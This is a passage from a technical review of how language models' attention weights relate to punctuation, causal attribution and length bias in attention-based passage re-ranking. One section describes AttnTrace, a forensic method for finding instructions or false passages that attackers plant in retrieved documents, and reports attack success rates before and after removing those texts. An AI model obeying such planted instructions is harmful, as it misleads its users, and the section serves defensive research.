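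The model depended more on punctuation as the distance grew. Tigges and colleagues ended each statement with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text about hats after it. The next table compares the effect of swapping the full stops with the effect of swapping the words before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each statement | Effect of full stops relative to words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
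| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the full stops mattered more than the words. In a re-ranking prompt, thousands of tokens can separate a passage from the query. This suggests that full stops could play a larger role in re-ranking than in a short story, although it isn't safe to extrapolate a trend from 22 tokens to thousands.

The stories follow a fixed template, so Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews. They selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly as positive or negative. They then replaced the vector of every comma with the average comma vector from the whole dataset. Accuracy fell from 100% to 81%. Removing only the component of the vectors that represents sentiment lowered accuracy to 82% when they did it at the commas and to 62% when they did it at every token. The commas therefore accounted for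 nearly half of the drop. Removing random components had almost no effect.

A token that only absorbs spare attention contributes nearly the same thing in every text, so replacing its contribution with an average should not hurt the model. Replacing the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with their average values left its accuracy unchanged. Using an average for the commas in Pythia lowered its accuracy by 19 points, so the commas must have held something specific to each review. This is strong evidence that at least one fairly old model uses information stored at punctuation marks when it judges sentiment.

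### Does the attention go to the relevant full stop?

A model could use the information stored at full stops while attending equally to all of them. The attention weights on those full stops would then be useless for ranking.

The party stories provide some evidence that attention depends on the query. When the question was about John, certain heads in Pythia attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words in that phrase. Tigges and colleagues observed this both with ordinary attention weights and with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. A ranking based on these heads would have given the relevant statement a higher score, and much of that score would have come from the comma. But the choice was between two short statements of the same form, and the researchers had picked these heads because they affected the answer, so an average over all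 heads might look very different.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models*, provide indirect evidence from retrieval. Their method saves computation by dividing a long input into blocks of 16 tokens and attending only to the blocks that best match the current query vector. The usual approach compares that vector with the average of a block's key vectors. Qiu and colleagues added a second average, taken over the punctuation marks alone:

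$$M(B) = \lambda\, M_0(B) + (1-\lambda)\, M_p(B)$$

$M_0(B)$ is the average key of all the tokens in block $B$, $M_p(B)$ is the average key of its punctuation marks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If a block contains one full stop, that token makes up 6% of the ordinary average. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it makes up 53% of the weighted average.

They tested both versions on Qwen3-8B, without retraining, by hiding a short fact in a long text. The scores show how well the model retrieved it when it could select one, two or four blocks, in addition to the start of the input and the most recent text:

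| Input length | Method | One block | Two blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | Ordinary average | 62.0 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | With punctuation | 69.0 | 89.2 | 98.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | Ordinary average | 64.6 | 85.8 | 98.0 |
| 32,000 tokens | With punctuation | 68.0 | 88.8 | 99.0 |

Giving punctuation more influence helped the model select the right block, which suggests that punctuation keys are related to the block's content. The improvement was largest when the model could select only one block. However, averaging 16 keys blurs them together, and emphasizing any single token might reduce the blur. A fair comparison would give the same extra influence to one ordinary word in each block, but the published results do not include this test. Qiu and colleagues expect that using every punctuation mark adds considerable noise and that a selected subset would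 work better.

### Why both accounts can be true

The evidence for storage is compatible with the evidence for resting places, because much of it concerns different tokens. The clearest resting places are a few tokens near the start of the input, and later full stops could still store information. Layers differ too, as the peak at layer 4 in two of Chauhan and colleagues' models suggests. Heads also differ, since Tigges and colleagues found that some mattered mainly when the words were changed and others mainly when the commas were changed. A single full stop could be a source of information for one head and a resting place for another.

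This also shows why recovering text from a vector is a weak test of whether the model uses that text. Before training their network, McCoy and colleagues rescaled each entry of the full stop's vector by its average and spread, so that a few very large entries would not dominate. When a full stop has massive activations, such rescaling can restore differences that the model's own normalization nearly erases. Their network could then recover text that has almost no effect on the model's attention heads.

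Attention weights also cannot show whether a head uses information stored at a full stop. Testing this requires holding the weights fixed and replacing the full stop's value vector with an average one or one from a different sentence. If the output changes to match the other sentence, the head was using information stored there, and if the output stays the same, it was not. Researchers could run this test on a re-ranking prompt, one head at a time, to measure how much of the attention to punctuation carries information about the passages.

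### What this means for ranking

If full stops can carry information about a passage, a ranking method should not simply ignore them. Suppose passage A is relevant and passage B is not, and they receive these invented amounts of attention:

| | Words, real query | Words, "N/A" | Full stops, real query | Full stops, "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Passage B | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

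Adding up all the attention under the real query puts B first, by 0.35 to 0.30, because B's full stops receive a lot of attention regardless of the query. Ignoring the full stops still puts B first, by 0.11 to 0.10, because most of the evidence for A was in its full stops. Subtracting the "N/A" scores from the words alone also leaves B ahead, by 0.05 to 0.04. A comes first, by 0.12 to 0.05, only if we subtract those scores from every token, including the full stops.

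In-context re-ranking subtracts in this way, and its filter would keep the full stops in A. Removing all punctuation would be safe only if attention to punctuation never depended on the query, but attention to the commas in the party stories does.

Storage also creates a problem that subtraction may not fix. The causal mask lets a full stop in the seventh passage attend to the six passages before it as well as to its own sentence. If that full stop stores information from the third passage, a query about the third passage could draw attention to it, and the method would credit the seventh passage. Subtracting the "N/A" run would not remove this error because the extra attention depends on the query.

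Researchers could measure how useful these scores are by ranking passages using only the corrected attention to punctuation. If that ranking were no better than chance, discarding punctuation would lose nothing. If it were clearly better, the score should include punctuation, though the part of the attention to punctuation that is the same for every query would still be noise.

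## The case against reading attention as importance

Attention weights cannot show whether a head uses the information stored at a full stop, and some researchers doubt that they measure importance at all. On this view, the length and punctuation biases both reflect the mistake of reading attention as importance. Whether a weight affects the answer depends on the value vector it multiplies and on what the rest of the model does with the head's output.

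If two passages in the input both name Elvis Presley as the singer of "Can't Help Falling in Love", a model may attend strongly to each, yet deleting either one would probably leave its answer unchanged. Correcting for length and punctuation would reduce two kinds of error but would still rely on the assumption that attention measures importance.

### The dispute of 2019

The argument began with models that are small by current standards. A recurrent network processed a text and produced a vector for each word, and each vector also contained information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

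In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in two ways. They first ranked words by how much the prediction changed when each was removed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. Kendall's τ, their measure of agreement, is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. For film reviews, τ averaged about 0.3, which means the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.14 for one class and 0.05 for the other. Agreement was much higher in a simpler model whose word vectors contained no information about the surrounding words.

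In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the word vectors fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found them for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. In a set of hospital records, however, a few words were enough to identify patients with diabetes, and changing the weights did change the positive predictions.

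In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In a model that attended to whole sentences, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class in about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. They also removed weights one after another until the class changed. Removing the largest weights first often took more removals than ordering them by gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each weight. In every model whose vectors included information from the surrounding text, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without that information, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

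Both papers point to the same cause. Once the vector for "was" contains information about "waste", the model can use either word to make its prediction, so the attention weight on a position no longer measures the importance of the word there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with word removal convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A typical film review has about 179 words and only two possible answers, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights could hardly matter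 there.

They then trained complete models to match the originals' predictions while using different attention weights, with some success. On film reviews, one such model was as accurate as the original, although its weights were very different. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching text by text, but large enough to show that the original weights were not the only possible ones.

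Their last test is the most relevant to ranking. They trained a simple classifier that processed each word separately, and they imposed the attention weights from outside. The scores are F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
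| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a different model on all four tasks, and helped more than the weights that the second model learned for itself. They evidently contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the tasks, even though the model that produced them made good predictions. So attention weights can identify useful words even when the original model's prediction does not depend on those weights.

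### What carries over to current models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute was largely about classifiers, whereas current language models generate text. The argument about mixed context is stronger for these models, because they have many layers of attention instead of one, and each layer mixes information between positions again. The results from shuffling weights are harder to transfer, since, as Serrano and Smith pointed out, almost any change might alter the output when a model chooses from a large vocabulary.

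Newer evidence suggests that the attention a position receives may not match its effect in transformers, the family that includes current language models. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a transformer trained on a number-theory problem. The positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. When the researchers replaced the model's internal vectors one position at a time, the position for 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention, and the position for 11 was not in the top ten. Attention correctly indicated that primes mattered but did not identify the most important ones.

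*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model followed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it failed. When the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them, but a method that sums over every head would also miss it.

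Models that write out their reasoning create a further problem, because the answer may attend mainly to the reasoning, which itself depended on a passage far back in the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced influence through the generated text instead of measuring only the direct link from the input to the answer. This improved all five attribution methods tested, by an average of 11% in one set of deletion tests and 16% in another.

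### Attribution by removal

The dispute now matters most for source attribution, the task of identifying which passage caused a given answer. That passage may not support the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, the sentence caused that answer even if nothing in the input supports it.

The direct approach is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Removing one passage at a time misses duplicates, as in the Elvis example. *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), removes random combinations instead:

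1. The method keeps or drops each sentence of the input at random, with equal chances.
2. It runs the model on what remains and records the probability of the original answer, converted to log odds.
3. After at least 32 such runs, it fits a linear formula that predicts the result from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

The fitting procedure sets most coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

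To see why removing passages in combination helps, suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of two Elvis passages is present and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so both score zero. If we remove random combinations instead, the average probability is 0.9 when the first passage is present and 0.5 when it is absent, because the second passage remains half the time. Each passage therefore scores 0.4, the difference between these averages. But with five duplicate passages, at least one of the other four remains in 15 cases out of 16, so each passage's score falls to 0.05. This example uses probabilities rather than log odds to keep the arithmetic simple.

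Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues evaluated attributions with two measures. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the *k* highest-scoring sources. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the sum of the scores predicts the ranking of many random removals. They compared ContextCite with a baseline that averages attention over all heads and sums it over the tokens of each sentence. The baseline came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly with Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, so whether raw attention works for attribution may depend on the model.

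### Fitting attention to the effects of removal

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) moved that cost into training. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and scores source $s$ for an answer $Y$ as

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{l,h} \sum_{j \in s} \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{k \in Y} a_{j,k}^{l,h}$$

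Here $a_{j,k}^{l,h}$ is the attention from answer token $k$ to source token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is that head's coefficient. The score is the one from in-context re-ranking, with the answer in place of the query and a different coefficient for each head. The coefficients chosen were those whose predictions correlated best with the measured effects of 32 random removals for each of 2,000 examples. Finding them takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model.

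AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new formula for each answer using many removals, and it consistently beat gradients and average attention. This held even with Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 removals.

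This weakens the strongest form of the case against attention. The weights of the right heads contain enough information to predict the effect of removal, even though their plain average often does not.

AT2 still sums attention over a source's tokens, and its training only weakly discourages a small constant error per token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry trained it on single tokens, removing each with a probability of one half. If every token's score is too high by $c$, the error in a prediction depends on how many tokens remain. In an input of 1,000 tokens, that number typically varies by only about 16 around 500, so the error varies by about $16c$. When scores are summed over whole passages, however, a passage with 400 more tokens than another gets an extra $400c$. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar method to predict the effect of removing parts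 of an image. It averages attention over each region's tokens instead, so a region gains nothing from size alone.

AT2 removes a token by hiding it from all the others in every layer. If it hides a sentence's words, the full stop cannot store information about them, so the effect of losing that information is attributed to the words. If it hides only the full stop, later tokens can still read the words. Training may therefore favour heads that attend to words over heads that read the same information from full stops. This bias should matter less for ranking whole passages, which contain both words and full stops.

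### Averaging only the highest weights

*AttnTrace*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), deals with security. An attacker may plant an instruction or a false statement in a document, and an investigator then wants to know which text led to the bad answer. The obvious way to prevent length bias is to average attention over a text's tokens, but this can bury one important sentence in a long text. AttnTrace averages only the $K$ tokens with the highest attention:

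$$e(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{top}_K(s)} A_j$$

$A_j$ is the attention token $j$ receives from the answer, averaged over all heads, and $K$ is normally 5.

This invented example compares the three ways to combine the weights. The short passages have 20 tokens and the long ones have 200. In each relevant passage, five tokens have a weight of 0.01 each. In the irrelevant passages, each full stop has a weight of 0.004, and there are two full stops in the short passage and ten in the long one. All other tokens have a weight of 0.0005.

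| Passage | Sum | Average | Top-5 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, relevant | 57.5 | 2.88 | 10.0 |
| Long, relevant | 147.5 | 0.74 | 10.0 |
| Short, irrelevant | 17.0 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| Long, irrelevant | 135.0 | 0.68 | 4.0 |

The sum ranks the long irrelevant passage above the short relevant one, and the average ranks the short irrelevant passage above the long relevant one. Only the top-5 average ranks both relevant passages first. Length still affects this score because a longer passage has more chances to contain a few high weights. The long irrelevant passage scores twice as high as the short irrelevant one because it has at least five full stops.

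The method also depends heavily on punctuation. Wang, Geng and colleagues observed that attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, and kept these because they suspected that the model uses them to collect information about the sentence. If they are right, the top five tokens summarize the text's influence well. But if a full stop receives the same attention whatever the answer is, averaging only the top five tokens gives that noise more weight than averaging all tokens would. The researchers did not test the method without punctuation.

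AttnTrace has a second component for duplicates. Five similar texts have to share the attention that one might have received alone. The method therefore scores 30 random samples, each with 40% of the texts, and averages the results. The next table shows the percentage of the five texts each method selected that the attacker had planted, with Llama-3.1 8B:

| Method | Planted instructions, MuSiQue | Planted false passages, HotpotQA |
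|---|---|---|
| Removing one text at a time | 17 | 27 |
| ContextCite | 72 | 74 |
| Keeping only one text at a time | 94 | 77 |
| TracLLM | 94 | 80 |
| Average attention | 77 | 75 |
| AT2 | 87 | 66 |
| AttnTrace | 99 | 95 |

*TracLLM* (2025), a removal-based method designed for long inputs, took 404 seconds per answer on MuSiQue, compared with 22 for AttnTrace and 2 for average attention. Removing one planted text at a time failed because the texts were near-duplicates. Keeping only one text at a time avoids this because no duplicate remains to produce the same answer.

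Most of AttnTrace's lead over average attention probably comes from the sampling. In a setting where $K$ mattered more than usual, using 5 tokens instead of 100 improved precision by about 10%. In the tests with planted instructions, all the texts were 100 words long, so those tests don't measure the effect of length.

AT2's results suggest a length effect. AT2 beat average attention on all three datasets with equal 100-word pieces but lost to it on all three with ordinary retrieved passages. AT2 sums over tokens, while average attention takes the mean, so unequal passage lengths could explain part of the reversal. Wang, Geng and colleagues instead attribute the reversal to shared attention and coefficients that transfer poorly to new tasks. Dividing AT2's scores by passage length would help distinguish these explanations.

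AttnTrace can also use one model's attention to investigate another's answer. With Llama-3.1 8B standing in for GPT-5, removing the five highest-scoring texts cut the success rate of planted instructions from 60% to zero. But such instructions are blatant and would influence most models. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found only modest agreement between models about which sentences mattered (median 0.451), and much less about single words (0.168).

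### Whether removal is a fair standard

Removing a passage also shortens the input, and the remaining text may no longer make sense. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal-based tests can penalize a method unfairly because the amount of information removed varies by method. When passages differ in length, the top-*k* drop could even reward length bias, since deleting five long passages removes more text than deleting five short ones.

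The tests also tend to favour methods that themselves work by removal. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared three methods, found this bias, and concluded that none was consistently best. Labelled evidence gives a more independent comparison. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) used it to test an attention-based method that selects heads by their causal effect. The method did best when the evidence included images, but existing attribution methods did better on text alone.

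Removing heads can also mislead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that a common way of switching off one head alters a mixture of all the heads in the layer. It recommends comparing the effect with that of matched heads, on data not used to choose the head.

### Why a ranking may not need a causal explanation

People who use attention for ranking can accept much of this criticism, because they can check a ranking against relevance labels without knowing what caused any answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple classifier illustrates how weights can be useful without fully explaining predictions. It benefited from another model's attention weights, even though that model's predictions did not strictly depend on them.

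Causal effect can even be the wrong thing to measure. If a model is asked who recorded a song and two passages name Elvis Presley, both are relevant, but removing either one changes nothing. Removing both may also change nothing if the model already knows the answer. A perfect measure of causal effect would then give a relevant passage a score of zero, while attention might still rank it highly.

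This reply justifies using attention to rank passages, but the length and punctuation biases are still a problem. Ranking a long irrelevant passage first is an error even if no one treats its score as an explanation. The reply also doesn't cover a system that tells its user which passage an answer came from, since that is a claim about cause. Such a system could use attention to choose a few candidates, then test the claim by removing them together and running the model just once more. Wang, Geng and colleagues did this kind of check on MuSiQue. After they removed the five texts with the highest attention scores, the success rate of a basic attack on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 77% to 1%.

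## Do longer passages get more attention than their relevance earns?

Chen and colleagues argued that in-context re-ranking (ICR) avoids length bias because the attention weights from each query token sum to one. Tran and colleagues and Tian and colleagues build on ICR but list a preference for longer documents among its weaknesses. All three groups describe the same sum, so simple arithmetic can show whether length bias is possible. Measuring how large it is in practice requires experiments, and there are very few.

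### Why a fixed total does not remove length bias

Suppose the input contains ten irrelevant passages of 100 tokens each, and the query attends evenly to all their tokens. Each passage gets 10% of the attention that goes to passages. If one grows to 500 tokens without becoming more relevant, its share rises to 36% and the share of each of the others falls to 7%. The long passage gets five times as much attention as a short one because it has five times as many tokens.

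More generally, a passage's attention mass is its number of tokens $n$ multiplied by the average weight per token $\bar a$. A short passage therefore ranks above a long one only if

$$\frac{\bar a_{\text{short}}}{\bar a_{\text{long}}} > \frac{n_{\text{long}}}{n_{\text{short}}}$$

A 100-token passage needs more than five times the weight per token to beat a 500-token passage.

A single head can easily meet this condition. Suppose five tokens in the short passage match the question, and all other tokens in both passages have the same score before the softmax. The short passage gets more total attention if each matching token has more than 81 times the weight of an ordinary one. Because the softmax uses exponentials, a score only about 4.4 higher is enough. If twenty tokens match, the threshold falls to 21 times the ordinary weight, or a score about 3.0 higher.

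ICR adds up the attention from all the heads, and many of them may barely respond to the question, so a long irrelevant passage could outscore a short relevant one. In an invented example with 1,024 heads, each unresponsive head gives 2% of its attention to the short relevant passage and 10% to the long irrelevant one, while each responsive head gives 50% to the short passage and 2% to the long one. At least 147 heads would have to be responsive for the short passage to get more attention overall. That is 14% of the heads, whereas methods that select heads usually keep 3% or fewer.

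So Chen and colleagues' argument fails as a general claim, because a sum of attention weights will favour long passages whenever most heads spread their attention widely.

### Where the claim about longer documents comes from

The claim that language models give longer passages too much attention is also poorly supported where it appears most plainly. Tian and colleagues write that language models have "intrinsic biases in attention allocation", including too much weight on longer documents and on punctuation. Their source is a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*.

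That survey is about social bias, which it defines as unequal treatment of social groups or unequal outcomes between them. It groups measures of bias by whether they use a model's word and sentence vectors, the probabilities it assigns to words, or the text it generates. It discusses attention under methods for reducing stereotypes. One method trains a model so that "he" and "she" have equal attention links to words such as "doctor". Another trains a model to spread its attention more widely, so that it relies less on words that name a social group. Neither method addresses document length or punctuation.

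The citation probably came from Chen and colleagues, who cite the same survey for the weaker claim that language models show various biases "in text generation". Tian and colleagues cite it for biases in attention allocation instead, and add document length to the list.

The stated purpose of the empty-query correction changed in a similar way. Chen and colleagues thought the softmax already accounted for length, and introduced the correction to deal with other biases. Tran and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce bias from document length and from tokens such as punctuation marks. This later description may well be right, but it isn't based on anything Chen and colleagues measured.

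Tian and colleagues' method does little to correct for length. It adds up the scores of a passage's tokens, then raises the total if those scores are spread evenly. This could favor a long irrelevant passage that gets a little attention everywhere over a short passage with one decisive name.

### A direct measurement in a recommender system

The clearest measurement of how summed attention varies with length comes from a study of product recommendation. In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that give a language model the titles of items a customer has already chosen and have it write the title of the next one. Using Llama-3.2 3B and Amazon data on toys, office products and books, they added up the attention each earlier title received while the model predicted the next item. This total rose almost linearly with the title's length.

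Relevance could explain this trend only if items with long titles were also better clues to what a customer wants next. That seems unlikely for toys or books, although the study did not test it. The result is good evidence that length itself increases attention mass, at least when each item is a title and the model has been trained for this task.

Li, Yang and colleagues then changed the attention calculation to remove the trend. They subtracted a number from each token's score before the softmax:

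$$z'_j = z_j - \log g(n_j), \qquad g(n) = \alpha n + \beta$$

Here $n_j$ is the length of the title that token $j$ belongs to, and the model learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with its other parameters. Subtracting $\log g(n_j)$ from a token's score divides its exponential by $g(n_j)$, giving $e^{z_j}/g(n_j)$. If $\beta$ is zero, a twenty-token title and a five-token title get equal total attention when their tokens have equal scores. A larger $\beta$ preserves part of the longer title's advantage.

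The correction made attention nearly independent of title length on all three datasets, but it had a smaller effect on the recommendations. The same study corrected a separate length bias in how the system scores the titles it might write, and the next table shows how much each correction contributed. The scores are nDCG@5, which counts only the top five recommendations. They are low because the model has to find one item among thousands.

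| Version | Toys | Office products | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 1.23 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Attention only | 1.30 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| Output only | 1.92 | 2.18 | 0.93 |
| Both | 1.95 | 2.24 | 0.98 |

Correcting attention helped in every case, but it added only 2% to 5% once the output correction was in place. Attention can evidently be strongly linked to length without doing much damage to the model's output, possibly because the rest of the model learns during training to compensate. A ranking method that uses the attention weights directly doesn't benefit from that compensation, so the same bias could hurt it more.

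### Short relevant documents against long irrelevant ones

The most direct test for document ranking, by Tran and colleagues, pairs a relevant document with an irrelevant one at least five times as long. Its win rate is the share of examples in which the relevant document scores higher than the longest irrelevant one.

| Model and heads | Win rate, uncorrected | Win rate, corrected | nDCG@10, uncorrected | nDCG@10, corrected |
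|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all heads | 27.27 | 57.39 | 10.03 | 21.77 |
| Mistral 7B, QR heads | 50.00 | 68.02 | 22.86 | 25.52 |
| Mistral 7B, CoRe heads | 56.02 | 71.91 | 23.29 | 27.68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, all heads | 31.25 | 59.09 | 10.81 | 25.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, QR heads | 57.39 | 67.89 | 25.67 | 28.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CoRe heads | 57.89 | 69.32 | 26.92 | 29.02 |
| GPT-4, written ranking | 67.05 | – | 30.10 | – |

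With Llama, using only the CoRe heads raised the win rate by 27 points, and subtracting the scores that an empty query produces raised it by 28. Doing both raised it by 38 points, rather than the 55 expected if the two improvements were independent, so they seem to remove much of the same error. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since both methods reduce the contribution of heads that spread their attention widely.

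The sample may be smaller than the 4,000-plus examples Tran and colleagues report. All four win rates for the full set of heads correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 176 (48, 101, 55 and 104), as does GPT-4's rate (118). A percentage picked at random would match a fraction of 176 less than 2% of the time, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Five of the thirteen win rates do not match, which could mean that the rows come from samples of different sizes.

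If the sample was 176 examples, each win rate has a margin of error of about seven points. The main result still holds, because 31% is far below one half and a gain of 28 points is far too large to be noise. Some of the smaller differences fall within that margin. Tran and colleagues point out that the CoRe heads in Llama beat GPT-4, but the difference would be only four examples, and GPT-4 had the higher nDCG@10.

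A more serious problem is that the test has no matching examples in which the two documents are equally long, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions. The questions do seem hard, since GPT-4's written rankings averaged 30.1 here, compared with 46.0 on six complete collections from the same benchmark.

Hard questions alone would push win rates down towards 50%, not to 27% or 31%, so the uncorrected results are strong evidence of a bias towards long documents. After the correction, the win rate for the full set of heads is 57% to 59%, which could reflect a remaining length bias, hard questions or both.

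For the same reason, the results do not support Tran and colleagues' conclusion that CoRe heads have no systematic bias towards longer passages. A win rate of 69% is compatible with a bias. If the same heads would win 85% of the time against documents of equal length, length would be lowering their win rate by 16 percentage points.

Even the bias in the uncorrected scores may not come only from the number of tokens. A long document can mention more of the query's words, and heads that respond to matching words would then score it higher because of its content. Researchers could separate these causes by padding each short relevant document with text from an unrelated article until it is as long as its competitor. The padding would contain nothing useful, so if the relevant documents' win rate rose sharply, the number of tokens would have to be the reason.

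### What subtraction can leave behind

Subtracting the attention under "N/A" removes a length effect completely if that effect is the same in both runs. But the real query may change the amount of attention that passages receive in general. If every passage token gains or loses the same amount $c$, the corrected score of a passage with $n$ tokens is

$$S_Q(d) - S_0(d) = r(d) + nc$$

where $r(d)$ is the change that relevance causes. The second term is proportional to length, and the subtraction does not touch it.

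$c$ could plausibly be positive or negative. A real question could draw attention away from the start of the input and towards the passages, which would make $c$ positive. But a real question is also longer than "N/A", and its later tokens can attend to its earlier ones. That leaves less attention for the passages and would make $c$ negative.

Suppose the input contains 5,000 passage tokens, and each gets a weight of 0.0001 under "N/A". A relevant passage of 100 tokens gains 0.005 because of its content, and an irrelevant passage of 500 tokens gains nothing. The table shows both passages' corrected scores for three values of $c$.

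| Change per token ($c$) | Short relevant passage | Long irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| +0.00002 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| −0.00002 | 0.003 | −0.010 |

In the second row, the long irrelevant passage scores higher than the relevant one. The change per token is tiny, but over 5,000 tokens it adds up to a tenth of all the attention. In the third row, the relevant passage scores higher by a wider margin than it should, and a long relevant passage would be penalized for its length. ICR's filter makes no difference in either case, because it removes only tokens that score unusually low within their own passage.

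A possible remedy is to take the median corrected score across all passage tokens and subtract it from each token's score before adding them up. Most passage tokens have nothing to do with any particular question, so the median should be a good estimate of $c$. In the example, subtracting it would restore 0.005 and 0 in every row. The remedy would work less well if the change varied between passages, for instance if those near the query gained more than those in the middle.

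### Dividing by length

A simpler remedy is to divide each passage's attention by its number of tokens. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), which measures how models use different parts of a character description, does this because longer segments collect more attention when attention is spread almost evenly across tokens. It reports "attention lift", which is the attention a segment receives divided by what it would receive if every token in the input got the same amount. A segment that makes up 10% of the input and gets 15% of the attention has a lift of 1.5. Within a single input, ranking passages by lift gives the same order as ranking them by average attention per token.

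Whether this is fair depends on why some passages are longer than others. Designers of search engines faced the same question decades ago, when they ranked documents by counting matching words. In 1994, Stephen Robertson and Stephen Walker suggested that a long document may use more words to cover the same content, or it may cover more topics. If it is just wordy, repetition inflates its count of matches, and dividing that count by length is reasonable. If it covers more topics, the part that answers the question may be just as good as a short document on that topic alone, and dividing by length would penalize the document for also covering other topics.

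If a long passage repeats the relevant fact five times, its relevant tokens may collect nearly five times as much attention as a single mention would, and averaging attention over the passage's tokens corrects for that. But if the passage states the fact once among four other topics, averaging shrinks the useful signal to about a fifth.

Real documents differ in both ways, and search engines settled on a compromise. BM25 adjusts its word counts with the factor

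$$1 - b + b\,\frac{n}{\bar n}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average document length. Setting $b$ to 0 ignores length and setting it to 1 corrects for it in full. A common choice is about 0.75.

The next example applies this factor to attention in passages of 100 and 500 tokens. The average length is 300 tokens, so the factor is 0.5 for the short passages and 1.5 for the long ones. Relevant content adds 20 units of attention, and each ordinary token adds 0.1, except in the short irrelevant passage, where each token adds 0.15 because the passage contains many commas.

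| Passage | Sum | Average per token | Sum divided by the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, relevant | 30 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Long, relevant | 70 | 0.14 | 47 |
| Short, irrelevant | 15 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Long, irrelevant | 50 | 0.10 | 33 |

Summing and averaging misrank the passages in the same way as in the earlier comparison with top-token averaging, and only the compromise ranks both relevant passages first. Other numbers would require a different value of $b$, so choosing it for a ranking method would require some labelled examples.

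The correction by Li, Yang and colleagues is a compromise of the same kind. Their $g(n)$ is also a straight line in $n$, and for one query token in one head, putting it inside the softmax ranks passages in the same order as dividing their totals by it afterwards. But putting it inside the softmax also changes what later layers compute, and the researchers trained the model with the correction in place. Dividing the totals afterwards doesn't change the model's computation and needs no training.

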